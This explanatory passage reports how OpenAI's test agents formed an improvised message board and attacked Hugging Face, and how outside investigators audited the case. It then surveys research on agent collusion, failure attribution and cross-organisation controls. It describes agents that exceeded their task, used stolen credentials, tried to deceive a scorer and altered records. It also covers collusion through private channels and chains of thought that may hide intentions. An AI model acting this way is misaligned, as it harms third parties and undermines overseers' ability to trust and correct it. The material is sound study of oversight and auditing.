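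Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. At least one refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could e-mail the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after receiving a veto on ethical grounds. More often, the agents noted the problem and carried on. In their search, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, as though it were the proper authority.

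At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents, including JAN183411, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

### What the group achieved

The agents got a long way into Hugging Face's systems but learned little there that would help them with the test. The second PHASEONE agent assigned other agents to look for a link between those systems and the programs in ExploitGym, but they found no evidence of one. By 13 July, the group still had no general way to deceive the scorer.

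Wijk and colleagues nevertheless think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have. For example, the agents learned part of the command that started the scorer because one of them sent that information back after submitting its task. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted the agents.

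The agents' study of sudden restarts illustrates the difficulty. They wanted to know why their machines occasionally went back to an earlier state. An early theory was that the machines were short of memory, but it lost support when other agents reported restarts without a shortage. Agents then sensibly built automatic logs to collect better evidence. But one agent predicted the next wave of restarts from the interval between two earlier waves and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, and no wave came at the predicted time.

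### Why the agents cooperated

Agents that could solve their tasks had little reason to look for help. The unsolvable tasks made up 22% of the test by OpenAI's count, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

But most agents given a task that no model had ever solved never joined the board. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 received such a task, while only about 1,200 agents in total used the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the longer it allowed them to reason. A persistent agent with a large reasoning budget had more time to run out of legitimate ideas and search its surroundings.

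Neither factor explains why agents that had found the board worked so hard for each other. OpenAI attributes this to having trained its models to cooperate. The models learn to divide work among several agents through an official messaging tool, and OpenAI believes that the habit carried over to situations without the tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels, and training then rewarded the result. In one of the training runs for the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, became much more common.

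This explanation is plausible and fits the notes from May, but it depends on OpenAI's own review. One researcher who spoke to Wijk and colleagues also mentioned the training to collaborate, but they could not investigate it because their agreement with OpenAI covered only seven questions. One of these, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the message boards used in training, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The independent evidence is therefore stronger on the unsolvable tasks than on the training.

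Agents may also have deferred to their peers and treated requests on the board as instructions. One agent justified the attack by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wu and colleagues had measured a similar readiness to continue another model's harmful work. But only 25 of the 100 agents in the sample mentioned an assignment and 21 mentioned wanting to help, so obedience alone doesn't explain why agents rushed to join. Many probably saw the attack as the most promising project available.

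The factors seem to have mattered at different stages. An unsolvable task led an agent to look for another way, and a large budget gave it time to find the board. Its training may have made it more likely to reply, and the other agents' activity then gave it something to join. Instructions may also have mattered. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, models attacked systems outside their task over 100 times less often when they had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. Those tests measured attacks, so they don't show whether the agents would also have cooperated less.

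### Eighteen thousand posts on a quiet wiki

A separate discovery suggests that agents can cooperate in this way even when their tasks are solvable. The website collusion.wiki has published about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them from a German-language wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were only supposed to read the web, but they had apparently found a way to edit the wiki. They first posted useful links there on 24 May 2026, began coordinating in large numbers on 16 June and made about 13,000 edits over the next week.

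Their task was to look up facts under time limits. An agent usually received five questions, one at a time, with long breaks between them, and sometimes had only about a minute to answer. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so exchanging answers could help them a great deal. Some of their tricks resemble those on the July board. When one agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it saved a backup under a name beginning with "ZZZ".

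collusion.wiki attributes the posts to OpenAI's internal agents on several grounds:

- Many of the more than 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Some 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses.
- Shortly after a page was written, OpenAI's tool for fetching web pages usually opened the same page.
- Visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI began to read the wiki on 21 June, and the posting almost stopped a day later.

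Each of these four pieces of evidence has another possible explanation. Anyone can choose a name, many companies rent computers from Azure, and OpenAI's customers also use its models to fetch pages. Its employees might have visited the wiki because they had heard about strange posts by a customer's agents. But an internal test explains all four better than an outside customer does, especially given the cost of running so many agents for weeks. The attribution is therefore quite likely to be right, but it is still an inference. The website was written without access to OpenAI's transcripts, and it notes that neither OpenAI's final report nor METR's explicitly mentions the wiki.

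They also believe these agents were different from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If both groups belonged to OpenAI, its agents formed large improvised networks during two quite different tasks within a month. That would support the explanation based on training, although the wiki's agents also had an obvious incentive to share their answers.

### What conventional programs would have done

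If OpenAI had run thousands of conventional testing programs with the same shared repository, each would have fetched the packages named in its code and tried the attacks its developers had listed. A program given an unsolvable task would have stopped with an error or continued until its time ran out. Thousands of programs retrying at once could have overloaded the repository, as the agents did on 4 July.

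A conventional program might also have left a stray folder behind, but other programs would have ignored it unless they were written to read it. Conventional programs can coordinate through shared storage, for instance with reservation files like those in Carlini's compiler project, but someone has to decide beforehand what the files mean. PHASEONE10841's request worked without any such agreement because the agents that found it could interpret an unfamiliar line of text and see a use for it.

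Once the agents had settled on a format, conventional code could do some of the work. Agents wrote scripts that split files into pieces and posted them, and other scripts that recorded restarts. About 3,100 messages on the board were automatic log entries of this kind.

The weakness that made the board possible was also a conventional one. The repository let its users see and add to each other's entries. Separate repositories would have prevented this board but might not have prevented others, because the agents also exchanged information through outside services and Hugging Face's own datasets. After the incident, OpenAI removed the repository from this test environment and restricted the agents' other connections.

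## Auditing agents by reading what they wrote

An *audit* is an attempt by someone other than the agents to establish what they did, why, and which of them caused the outcome. With conventional programs, the first part can be easy. Suppose the training centre that bought the 40 chairs requires a manager's approval for any order above 5,000 euros. An auditor can turn this rule into a database query and run it on a year of orders:

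```
SELECT order_number, buyer, total
FROM orders
WHERE total > 5000 AND approved_by IS NULL
```

The database returns every logged order that broke the rule, and another auditor who runs the same query gets the same list. The query misses orders placed by phone, and an employee can evade it by splitting an order of 6,000 euros into two of 3,000. But the auditor knows exactly what the query checks and can write another for split orders.

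Now suppose the centre uses agents and forbids them to commit to a purchase before checking the budget. The log contains sentences such as "That should work, thanks", and no query can list every sentence that commits the centre to something. The auditor has to read the messages or get a language model to read them. If 100 of 63,000 messages break the rule, a model that finds all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the others will also produce 629 false alarms, so only about one in seven of the messages it flags will be a real violation.

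### Six days with 70,000 messages

Wijk and colleagues had this problem on a much larger scale when they investigated the message board of OpenAI's test agents. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the board. Most were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. The rest included about 63,000 ordinary messages. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long.

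Even short messages could be hard to understand. The one that started the board contains the words "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent wanted ideas because its task was to exploit a bug whose output no other part of the program used, or "consumed". The investigators could work this out because they had the agent's transcript, but the words alone might suggest a search for customers. The investigators misread another word, "PHASEONE", which appears in many messages, as a phase of some large project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit to OpenAI.

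Reading everything was out of the question. If a person needs 30 seconds per message, the messages alone take

```
70,000 × 30 seconds = 2,100,000 seconds ≈ 583 hours
```

or about 15 weeks of full-time work, which a small team could manage. The transcripts would take far longer. Assume that each has 2 million tokens, that a token is three quarters of a word on average, and that a person reads 250 words a minute:

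```
1,300 × 2,000,000 × 0.75 = 1.95 billion words
1.95 billion ÷ 250 = 7.8 million minutes = 130,000 hours
```

Reading all the transcripts would take one person 65 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Even if each had read for 14 hours a day, they would have covered about 0.2% of the transcripts.

### AI analysts and their mistakes

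Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading. By the third visit, OpenAI let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read 2.6 billion tokens once in six and a half minutes. They ran twelve searches through all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to warn a person. The model picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then examined the highest-rated entries and a random selection, and wrote reports. The whole investigation used about $400,000 of API credits (paid access to OpenAI's models), or roughly $300 per transcript.

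This made reading fast, but somebody still had to check the results. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators often found hard to follow and which often failed to highlight the most important findings. Some reports were wrong. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that considered warning a person returned ten cases, several of them false alarms.

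The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Those agents were part of the same attack, so their approval was no reason to worry less.

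Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model as the analysts. The investigators didn't catch any analyst lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. Analysts from another company would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might not have wanted to show its transcripts to a competitor.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But no one had the 65 years this would have taken, so the realistic alternative was to read a few dozen transcripts and guess about the rest.

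### Gaps in the evidence

During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided a much broader set.

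The investigators ran the test again with the new set. Their AI analyst found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more, while the last had no identifiable author. This was a good test because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, so comparing them could reveal gaps in either. Without the test, the final report might have been based on less than a third of the activity.

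Other gaps remained:

- **Lost activity.** When an agent's machine went back to an earlier state, the latest part of its transcript could disappear. The final data cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. One agent found messages that it had written itself but did not remember, because the reset had erased them from its context too.
- **Other channels.** The data leave out what agents exchanged away from the main board, which the investigators think was a small part of their communication.
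- **Missing times.** The transcripts gave no time for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was nine hours out. Such an error could reverse the order of two agents' ideas and make the imitator look like the inventor.
- **Possible edits.** OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators found no successful edits but could not rule them out.
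- **No reruns.** OpenAI had deactivated the internal model that most of the attacking agents used. The investigators could not question it or test what its agents would have done without the board.

Wijk and colleagues report that about 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had deliberately altered, though all the alterations they found were small and obvious tests. On 6 October 2026, METR argued that developers should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because the systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Just as a bank wouldn't let its cashiers edit the security footage, developers shouldn't give agents write access to the only record of what they did.

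### Who sets the terms of an audit

OpenAI also had a say in what the investigators examined and published. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the agreed starting date, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the earlier training and the later intrusion into its own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation from the review.

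OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. The investigators' private version had more than 100 direct quotations from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, which paraphrases the rest. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the API credits. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

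A reader on the discussion site LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, praised the investigators but called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The reader objected that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents, while OpenAI takes credit for an independent investigation. They wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has to plane crashes, and full control over what they publish.

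The criticism of the terms is fair, even though OpenAI was quite cooperative within them. It invited the investigators back twice and supplied the data they needed to test for gaps. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI hired the firm itself. A company with more to hide could offer less access or none. An investigator with a legal right to the records could also choose the questions and dates, which matters a great deal when the causes may lie in training weeks earlier.

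### Which agent caused the failure

Most failures of multi-agent systems are more ordinary than an attack on another company. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues sorted failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design or specification, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. For example, an agent may repeat a step it has completed, fail to ask about an unclear request, or declare the job finished too early. These categories help a developer describe what went wrong, but someone still has to find the step where it happened.

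Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this. They collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer questions requiring, for instance, web searches. They then looked for the *decisive error* in each run. Write Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. The action of agent i at step t is a decisive error if

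```
Z(original run) = 1   and   Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
```

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts. Suppose the buyer's agent writes "That should work, thanks" without its manager's agreement, and the seller's agent then books a split delivery of chairs. The buyer's agent could have prevented the mistake by writing "I'll need to confirm this", and the seller's agent could have done so by asking for a formal acceptance. The definition selects the buyer's agent because it acted first. This gives developers a consistent place to start, but it doesn't settle who was more at fault, and a court might well decide differently.

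Three experts first identified the decisive errors by hand. They spent about 84 hours on 184 cases, or 27 minutes per case, although the longest logs had only 130 steps. Sometimes they had to visit the same websites as an agent to find out whether it had missed the information or the information was not there. They were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers and discussed these until they agreed.

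The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly picked which half of the log contained the error. The table gives averages over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
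| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log identified the right agent in slightly more than half the cases, but found the right step less often than guessing would. The best method for finding the step barely beat a random guess. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer and was close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models that reason at length before answering, did not do consistently better.

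The methods were still somewhat useful. On logs from one carefully built system, the whole-log method came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, which could save a person some reading. All three methods also correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often across that system's logs. Many uncertain answers can therefore help a developer decide which agent to improve, but someone investigating a single accident needs the right answer for that case.

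All these models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do much better. GPT-5.6 Sol traced 93 messages in OpenAI's transcripts, which shows that a newer model can search very long records. But finding who wrote a message is easier than working out what would have happened without it, because the message is probably in its author's transcript, and nobody has a transcript of the run in which the agent didn't send it.

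The definition also fails when several agents could have caused the same outcome. If PHASEONE10841 had never started its message board, OpenAI's agents might have gathered on the earlier one and attacked Hugging Face anyway. In that case its message was not a decisive error, and perhaps no other single action was either, even though hundreds of agents took part. An auditor would then have to look for the conditions that made the attack likely, such as the unsolvable tasks and the shared repository, instead of one responsible agent.

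### What written reasons leave out

An agent's messages can leave out much of what it is thinking. Anthropic's Rust agent, for example, presented its contest to the other agents as fair but privately expected Rust to win. An agent's chain of thought can also be incomplete, even though it looks like direct evidence of why the agent acted. The model generates that text too, and it need not include everything that influenced the action.

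On OpenAI's board, many agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. These passages are more credible because the agents seem to have expected the scorer to read their actions but not their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search could only find intentions that an agent had written down and that the AI analysts recognised.

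Training could make such evidence less reliable. If developers penalise a model for writing down a plan to cheat, it may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Even without such training, an agent might write its reasoning differently if it expects an auditor to read it. Ordinary-looking text can also convey meanings between models that a human reader misses.

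Written plans can mislead in the other direction too, because agents don't always carry them out. An auditor who read only the first proposal to leave signals for OpenAI's other agents would have thought that the agent that wrote it ran the experiment, but the agent called it off.

### Judging agents by what they did

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by measuring the result of the agents' choices. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of agents that should be working towards a common goal. The agents discuss a task over several rounds, then each makes its choices through tool calls. The tasks include assigning software repairs to programmers and transferring patients between hospitals. Because the researchers designed the tasks, they can calculate how good each combination of choices is for the group.

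Suppose agents A, B and C have to share three jobs, worth 10, 8 and 6 points to the team if somebody does them. Normally each takes one job, and the team scores 24. If A and B secretly agree to work together on the 8-point job while C does the 6-point job as usual, nobody does the most valuable one and the team scores 14. The loss, which the researchers call *regret*, is

```
normal score − score with A and B's choices = 24 − 14 = 10
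```

A and B count as collusive if the loss reaches a threshold that the auditor has chosen. Colosseum compares this result with the judgement of a language model that reads the conversation. Together, the two measurements can distinguish four situations:

| | Choices do not favour the secret goal | Choices favour the secret goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation seems innocent** | No sign of collusion | Hidden collusion |
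| **Conversation contains a collusive plan** | Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" | Direct collusion |

Nakamura and colleagues often found agents that planned to collude but then made harmless choices. An auditor who read only the messages would therefore have overestimated the harm. Agents may abandon such a plan, coordinate badly or have no chance to carry it out in the task.

To describe agents that care about both goals, the researchers use a weight λ between 0 and 1:

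```
agent's score = (1 − λ) × team's score + λ × secret goal's score
```

At λ = 0 an agent works only for the team, and at λ = 1 only for the secret goal. Suppose sharing the 8-point job gives A and B 20 points towards their secret goal, and the normal division of jobs gives them none. Colluding is then worth (1 − λ) × 14 + λ × 20 to them, and behaving normally is worth (1 − λ) × 24. The two are equal at λ = 1/3, and below that A and B make the same choices as honest agents. An audit of this task would then find nothing, although the same agents might collude on a task where the team has less to lose.

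The researchers also gave pairs of agents a private channel without telling them to pursue any secret goal. Most of the nineteen models they tested showed some tendency to collude, but the conversations could be hard to judge. In one example from a private channel, an agent claims the job of copying posters because it has the right skills, and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. Most people would call that sensible planning. In another example, from agents the researchers had told to collude, one agent proposes pushing the others towards the heavy work while it plays a prank on the teacher.

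The loss doesn't prove a secret agreement either, because the team would have lost the same 10 points if A and B had both picked the 8-point job by accident. Colosseum therefore also measures whether the coalition gained an advantage, and compares runs with and without private channels. This gives much better evidence than one bad result, but it requires a simulated task that the researchers can repeat.

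Outside a simulation, the auditor often has no normal score to compare against, just as a regulator watching real sellers has no undisputed competitive price. In Colosseum, each agent also makes its choices in a single step. This avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues had with long logs, where an early mistake may do no damage until many steps later.

### Text compared with vectors

The record of OpenAI's agents has gaps, but in some ways it is far richer than what conventional programs leave behind. A typical network log lists the time, sender, receiver and size of each packet (a small unit in which networks carry data). Such a log could have shown thousands of connections to the shared repository and then a wave of traffic to Hugging Face, but not that the agents believed in a check that didn't exist, or that some of them doubted whether the attack was ethical.

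By reading what the agents wrote, investigators could see that many agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked, and could look for the source of the mistaken belief. Otherwise, they might reasonably have concluded that the whole group wanted to steal solutions. A developer can act on this finding, for instance by stating in the instructions how the test will be scored. A conventional program's source code would explain its behaviour more reliably, but no such code exists for an agent's decision to join the attack.

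This advantage depends on agents continuing to communicate in words. Developers could instead let agents send each other *vectors*, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a language model. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000), while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. The receiving model might be able to use only a small part of that, but agents could still save time and pass on details they would lose by using words.

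An auditor would then have a complete record of the exchange but almost no idea what it meant. Another model could try to translate the vectors into English, but the auditor would have no original sentence to check the translation against. A person with the right transcript can understand even a request as clumsy as "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", but could not read the same request as a list of 4,096 numbers.

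## Agents of different organisations: the Australian framework of 2026

When outside investigators reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI held nearly all the records. It could copy the message board, search the transcripts and change the test environment afterwards. But if a training centre's agent orders chairs from a supplier's agent, each firm has only its own agent's transcript. Neither can test the two agents together without the other's help, and neither can shut down the other's agent.

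The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, deals with this situation in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report it wrote for Australia's industry department in August 2026. The researchers work out who could prevent or limit each kind of failure, and they identify some failures that nobody can currently stop.

### From one organisation to many

A year earlier, the institute had studied the simpler case of agents that a single organisation sets up and runs. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) described six ways such a group can fail: errors that spread from agent to agent, misunderstandings, faults that similar models share, a tendency to agree with the group, wrong assumptions about what other agents know, and goals that partly conflict. They explained how to find and analyse these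 failures but proposed no remedies, and they left business partnerships and markets to later work.

The 2026 framework adds the remedies, which it calls controls, and divides systems into three tiers according to the rules that all the agents' owners share:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation runs every agent and can inspect, test or stop any of them.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations run agents under common rules, which they have negotiated or a platform has set.
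- **Open environments.** Agents meet on the internet with no common authority.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* compares the middle tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow shared rules.

A firm can leave the first tier without noticing. If it builds a customer-service agent for people and a customer sends an agent instead, the firm is now dealing with an agent it doesn't control.

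The same risk can also require a different response in each tier. Reid and colleagues warned that agents built on similar models share weaknesses. A firm that runs all the agents can respond by using several models, but a firm that deals with a supplier's agent may not know which model it uses unless their agreement requires the supplier to disclose it.

The framework covers only agents built on language models, and at least one of them must belong to an organisation. It leaves out people who deliberately break the agreed rules, and it makes no policy recommendations. For the middle tier, it separates what each firm can do alone from what requires an agreement or shared technical systems:

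| Failure | What a firm can do alone | What the firms need to do together, or through a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Agents give the same word different meanings | Have its agent ask when a request is unclear | Define important terms and enforce a message format |
| Harmful instructions spread between firms | Filter messages and limit what its agent may do | Test the agents together and label each instruction with its origin |
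| Agents collude | Monitor its own agents' messages and reasoning | Require every firm to monitor, and look for prices that move together |
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Little, because others can take whatever it leaves | Set quotas or prices, and slow everyone down when supplies run low |
| Many agents react to the same signal at once | Little | Delay transactions and pause trading automatically |
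| An agent makes a deal that nobody authorised | Have a person approve large purchases | Have both agents confirm the terms, and allow time to cancel |
| Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Sign its own records | Share a system of identities and a log that reveals tampering |

Firms have little reason to adopt the controls on collusion voluntarily, because they profit when their agents collude. The institute therefore wants the shared agreement to make those controls compulsory.

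In open environments, a firm has two options. It can give its agent a narrow job and few permissions, which is possible today but makes the agent less flexible. Or it can let a more capable agent deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option depends on shared registers and reputation systems that mostly don't exist yet.

### Forty chairs become 160

Suppose the training centre and the supplier trade through the same online platform. The centre's agent writes, "40 of the stackable chairs, usual price, by the 30th." The supplier recently began selling these chairs in cartons of four, so its agent takes 40 to mean cartons. It replies, "Confirmed, 40 by the 30th," and enters 40 cartons in the order tool. The centre expects 40 chairs for 3,400 euros, but the supplier prepares to deliver 160 for 13,600 euros.

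Both agents have a written agreement on the number 40, so neither has a reason to raise an alarm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the cause *semantic divergence*, in which two sides use the same word with different meanings. A fixed message format doesn't always prevent this, but it would have helped here because a Peppol order requires a unit code with every quantity.

The next table applies the framework to this order. The entries for the regulator go beyond the framework, which doesn't recommend any rules.

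| | Prevent | Detect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The centre** | Have a manager approve orders above 5,000 euros | Compare the confirmed total with the budget | Ask to cancel; it cannot cancel the supplier's order alone |
| **The supplier** | Have its agent state the number of chairs and the total price | Flag an order four times the usual size | Hold the delivery, or take back 120 chairs |
| **The platform** | Require a unit and a total for every order | Compare what the two agents say they agreed | Provide a cancellation period and an arbitrator |
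| **The regulator** | Require platforms to offer such confirmations | Notice a pattern in reported errors, but not one order | Very little for a single order |

The platform's comparison is probably the most useful of these controls. Before the deal is final, each agent would send the platform a form with the item, quantity, unit and total. The centre's agent would enter 40 single chairs and 3,400 euros, and the supplier's agent 40 cartons and 13,600 euros. A few lines of conventional code could detect that the forms don't match and stop the order.

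This only works if each agent fills in the form from its own understanding of the deal. If the centre's agent copies the supplier's form, the two will match despite the mistake. The centre's own software could still catch it, because the total of 13,600 euros would be far above the centre's limit for orders without a manager's approval. No message before the forms had contained a total for the software to check.

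The comparison also can't catch an error that both forms contain, such as 400 chairs when the centre's employee asked for 40, and only the centre knows what its employee wanted.

The institute gives a similar example. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong and could not have known about the correction. The buyer could have prevented the purchase by making its agent check again before closing the deal. Once the deal is closed, the buyer has to rely mainly on the marketplace's dispute process.

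Mistakes cost less to correct early. Cancelling the 120 extra chairs costs almost nothing on the day of the order, but after delivery somebody has to pay for a lorry to collect them. A 24-hour cancellation period would add little inconvenience to an order due in two weeks, but it only helps if someone checks the order in that time.

### What conventional exchange already provides

The Australian department's summary, also called *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, states that none of the failures is entirely new, but also describes "entirely new types of failure". Both statements can be true. Collusion, for example, is impossible for a single agent, but human sellers have done it for centuries. The department argues that agents make such failures faster and larger, and leave people less time to intervene.

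Firms that exchange conventional messages have developed ways to limit similar problems, and some of these work for agents too.

Digital certificates work almost the same way for AI agents as for conventional software. With a certificate, the centre's software can verify that a message came from the supplier's system and that nobody altered it on the way. This check works the same whether the message contains a product code or a sentence. But the certificate doesn't show that the supplier's agent had permission to make an offer, or that it understood the request.

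Rate limits, which cap how many messages a sender may send in a given time, also work without knowledge of the content. They would have slowed the agents in Anthropic's experiment that requested a place in a queue 30 times a second. They offer less protection against expensive mistakes, because a single message can commit a firm to an order for 10,000 chairs unless its order tool has a cap.

Automatic trading halts depend more on data having a fixed meaning. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7% below the previous day's close early enough in the day. They can do this because every trade has a price in a standard form and all the exchanges follow the same rule. A platform for agents could similarly pause trading when structured orders rise suddenly, but it would have trouble measuring a similar rise in promises written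 in free text. On the open internet, nobody could halt all the agents at once. The institute adds that an operator who tried to halt them might not have the legal authority to interrupt other people's business.

Trading-partner agreements, the contracts under which firms exchange electronic orders, depend above all on messages having fixed meanings. They typically specify which message counts as an order, when it counts as received and when it becomes binding. Firms can't write these rules for every sentence an agent might produce. But they could agree that free text is only negotiation and that nothing binds either side until both have accepted a structured order. The agents could still work out a split delivery in plain language, and the structured order would include a unit, a total and a date.

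### Promises made by software

The law had to deal with contracts made by machines well before language models existed. The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' commission on trade law adopted in 2024, is a template that countries can turn into national law. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the software did. An automated system's actions count as those of the person or firm that uses it, unless the two sides have agreed on another procedure. The supplier therefore couldn't escape an order by arguing that its agent, not the company, had accepted it.

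The Model Law also bars the other side from relying on a system's action if the firm using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known this. Suppose a fault makes the supplier's conventional program offer the 85-euro chairs for 85 cents. The supplier didn't expect that price, and a buyer who knows the market should realise it is a mistake.

An agent's improvised promise is harder to judge. Suppose the supplier's agent, trying to close the sale, offers free repairs for ten years. Nobody at the supplier had thought of such an offer, but the supplier knew that agents sometimes promise things they shouldn't. A court could find that the supplier should have expected some improvised promise, or that it could not have expected this one. If only the buyer's agent had read the offer, the court would also have to decide what the buyer knew. This problem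 would hardly arise with a conventional ordering program, because the order form has no field for such an offer.

Ordinary contract law has to settle the dispute over the wrong quantity, because accepting an order for 40 is not an unexpected action and the firms disagree about what "40" meant. A court might look at past orders, the catalogue and the words "usual price". A usual price of 85 euros a chair would support the centre, while a catalogue that clearly listed cartons would support the supplier.

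The institute leaves such questions to lawyers, but it points out that an injured party may have nobody to claim against when no single agent's action was decisive.

### Proving which agent acted

To settle these disputes, the firms need to know which agent did what and on whose authority. Within one organisation, the technology for this largely exists. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving every running copy of an agent its own identity in the firm's existing access system and linking that identity to a named, responsible person. Agents should not share accounts or use an employee's password, because the log would record the wrong actor.

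When the agents belong to different organisations, each firm could keep and digitally sign its own records. If the firms shared a system of identities, an investigator could combine their records into one sequence. A signature proves that the firm vouched for its record and makes later changes visible, but it doesn't prove that the record was accurate to begin with. In the chair example, the combined log would show that the two agents agreed on 40, but the investigator would need the supplier's transcript to discover the word "cartons".

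On the open internet, the main obstacle is that no widely trusted body issues digital identities and credentials to agents. The technical standards for them are already mature. The institute draws a comparison with Let's Encrypt, a free service that made certificates for secure websites nearly universal. Nobody has agreed to fund or run an equivalent for agents.

Withdrawing a credential is also difficult. Without a central issuer in contact with everyone who might check the credential, a firm has no reliable way to announce that its agent no longer has permission to buy. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for weeks.

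On Moltbook, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 human owners. If a reputation system had counted each agent as an independent voice, one owner with hundreds of agents could have manufactured a good reputation. The institute calls this a *Sybil attack*, a standard computer security term for one party posing as many.

Payment companies have made more progress because they already know their customers. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to pay on their behalf. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can all recognise that an agent made the purchase.

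Official work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a possible demonstration project that would apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents, including ways to log their actions. It was not offering a standard that firms could adopt. Singapore's government and Australia's cybersecurity agency also published guidance on agents in 2026, but the institute lists both mainly as help with governing single agents. A buyer and a supplier who want to join their records today would therefore have to work out most of the details themselves.

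### Which controls anyone has measured

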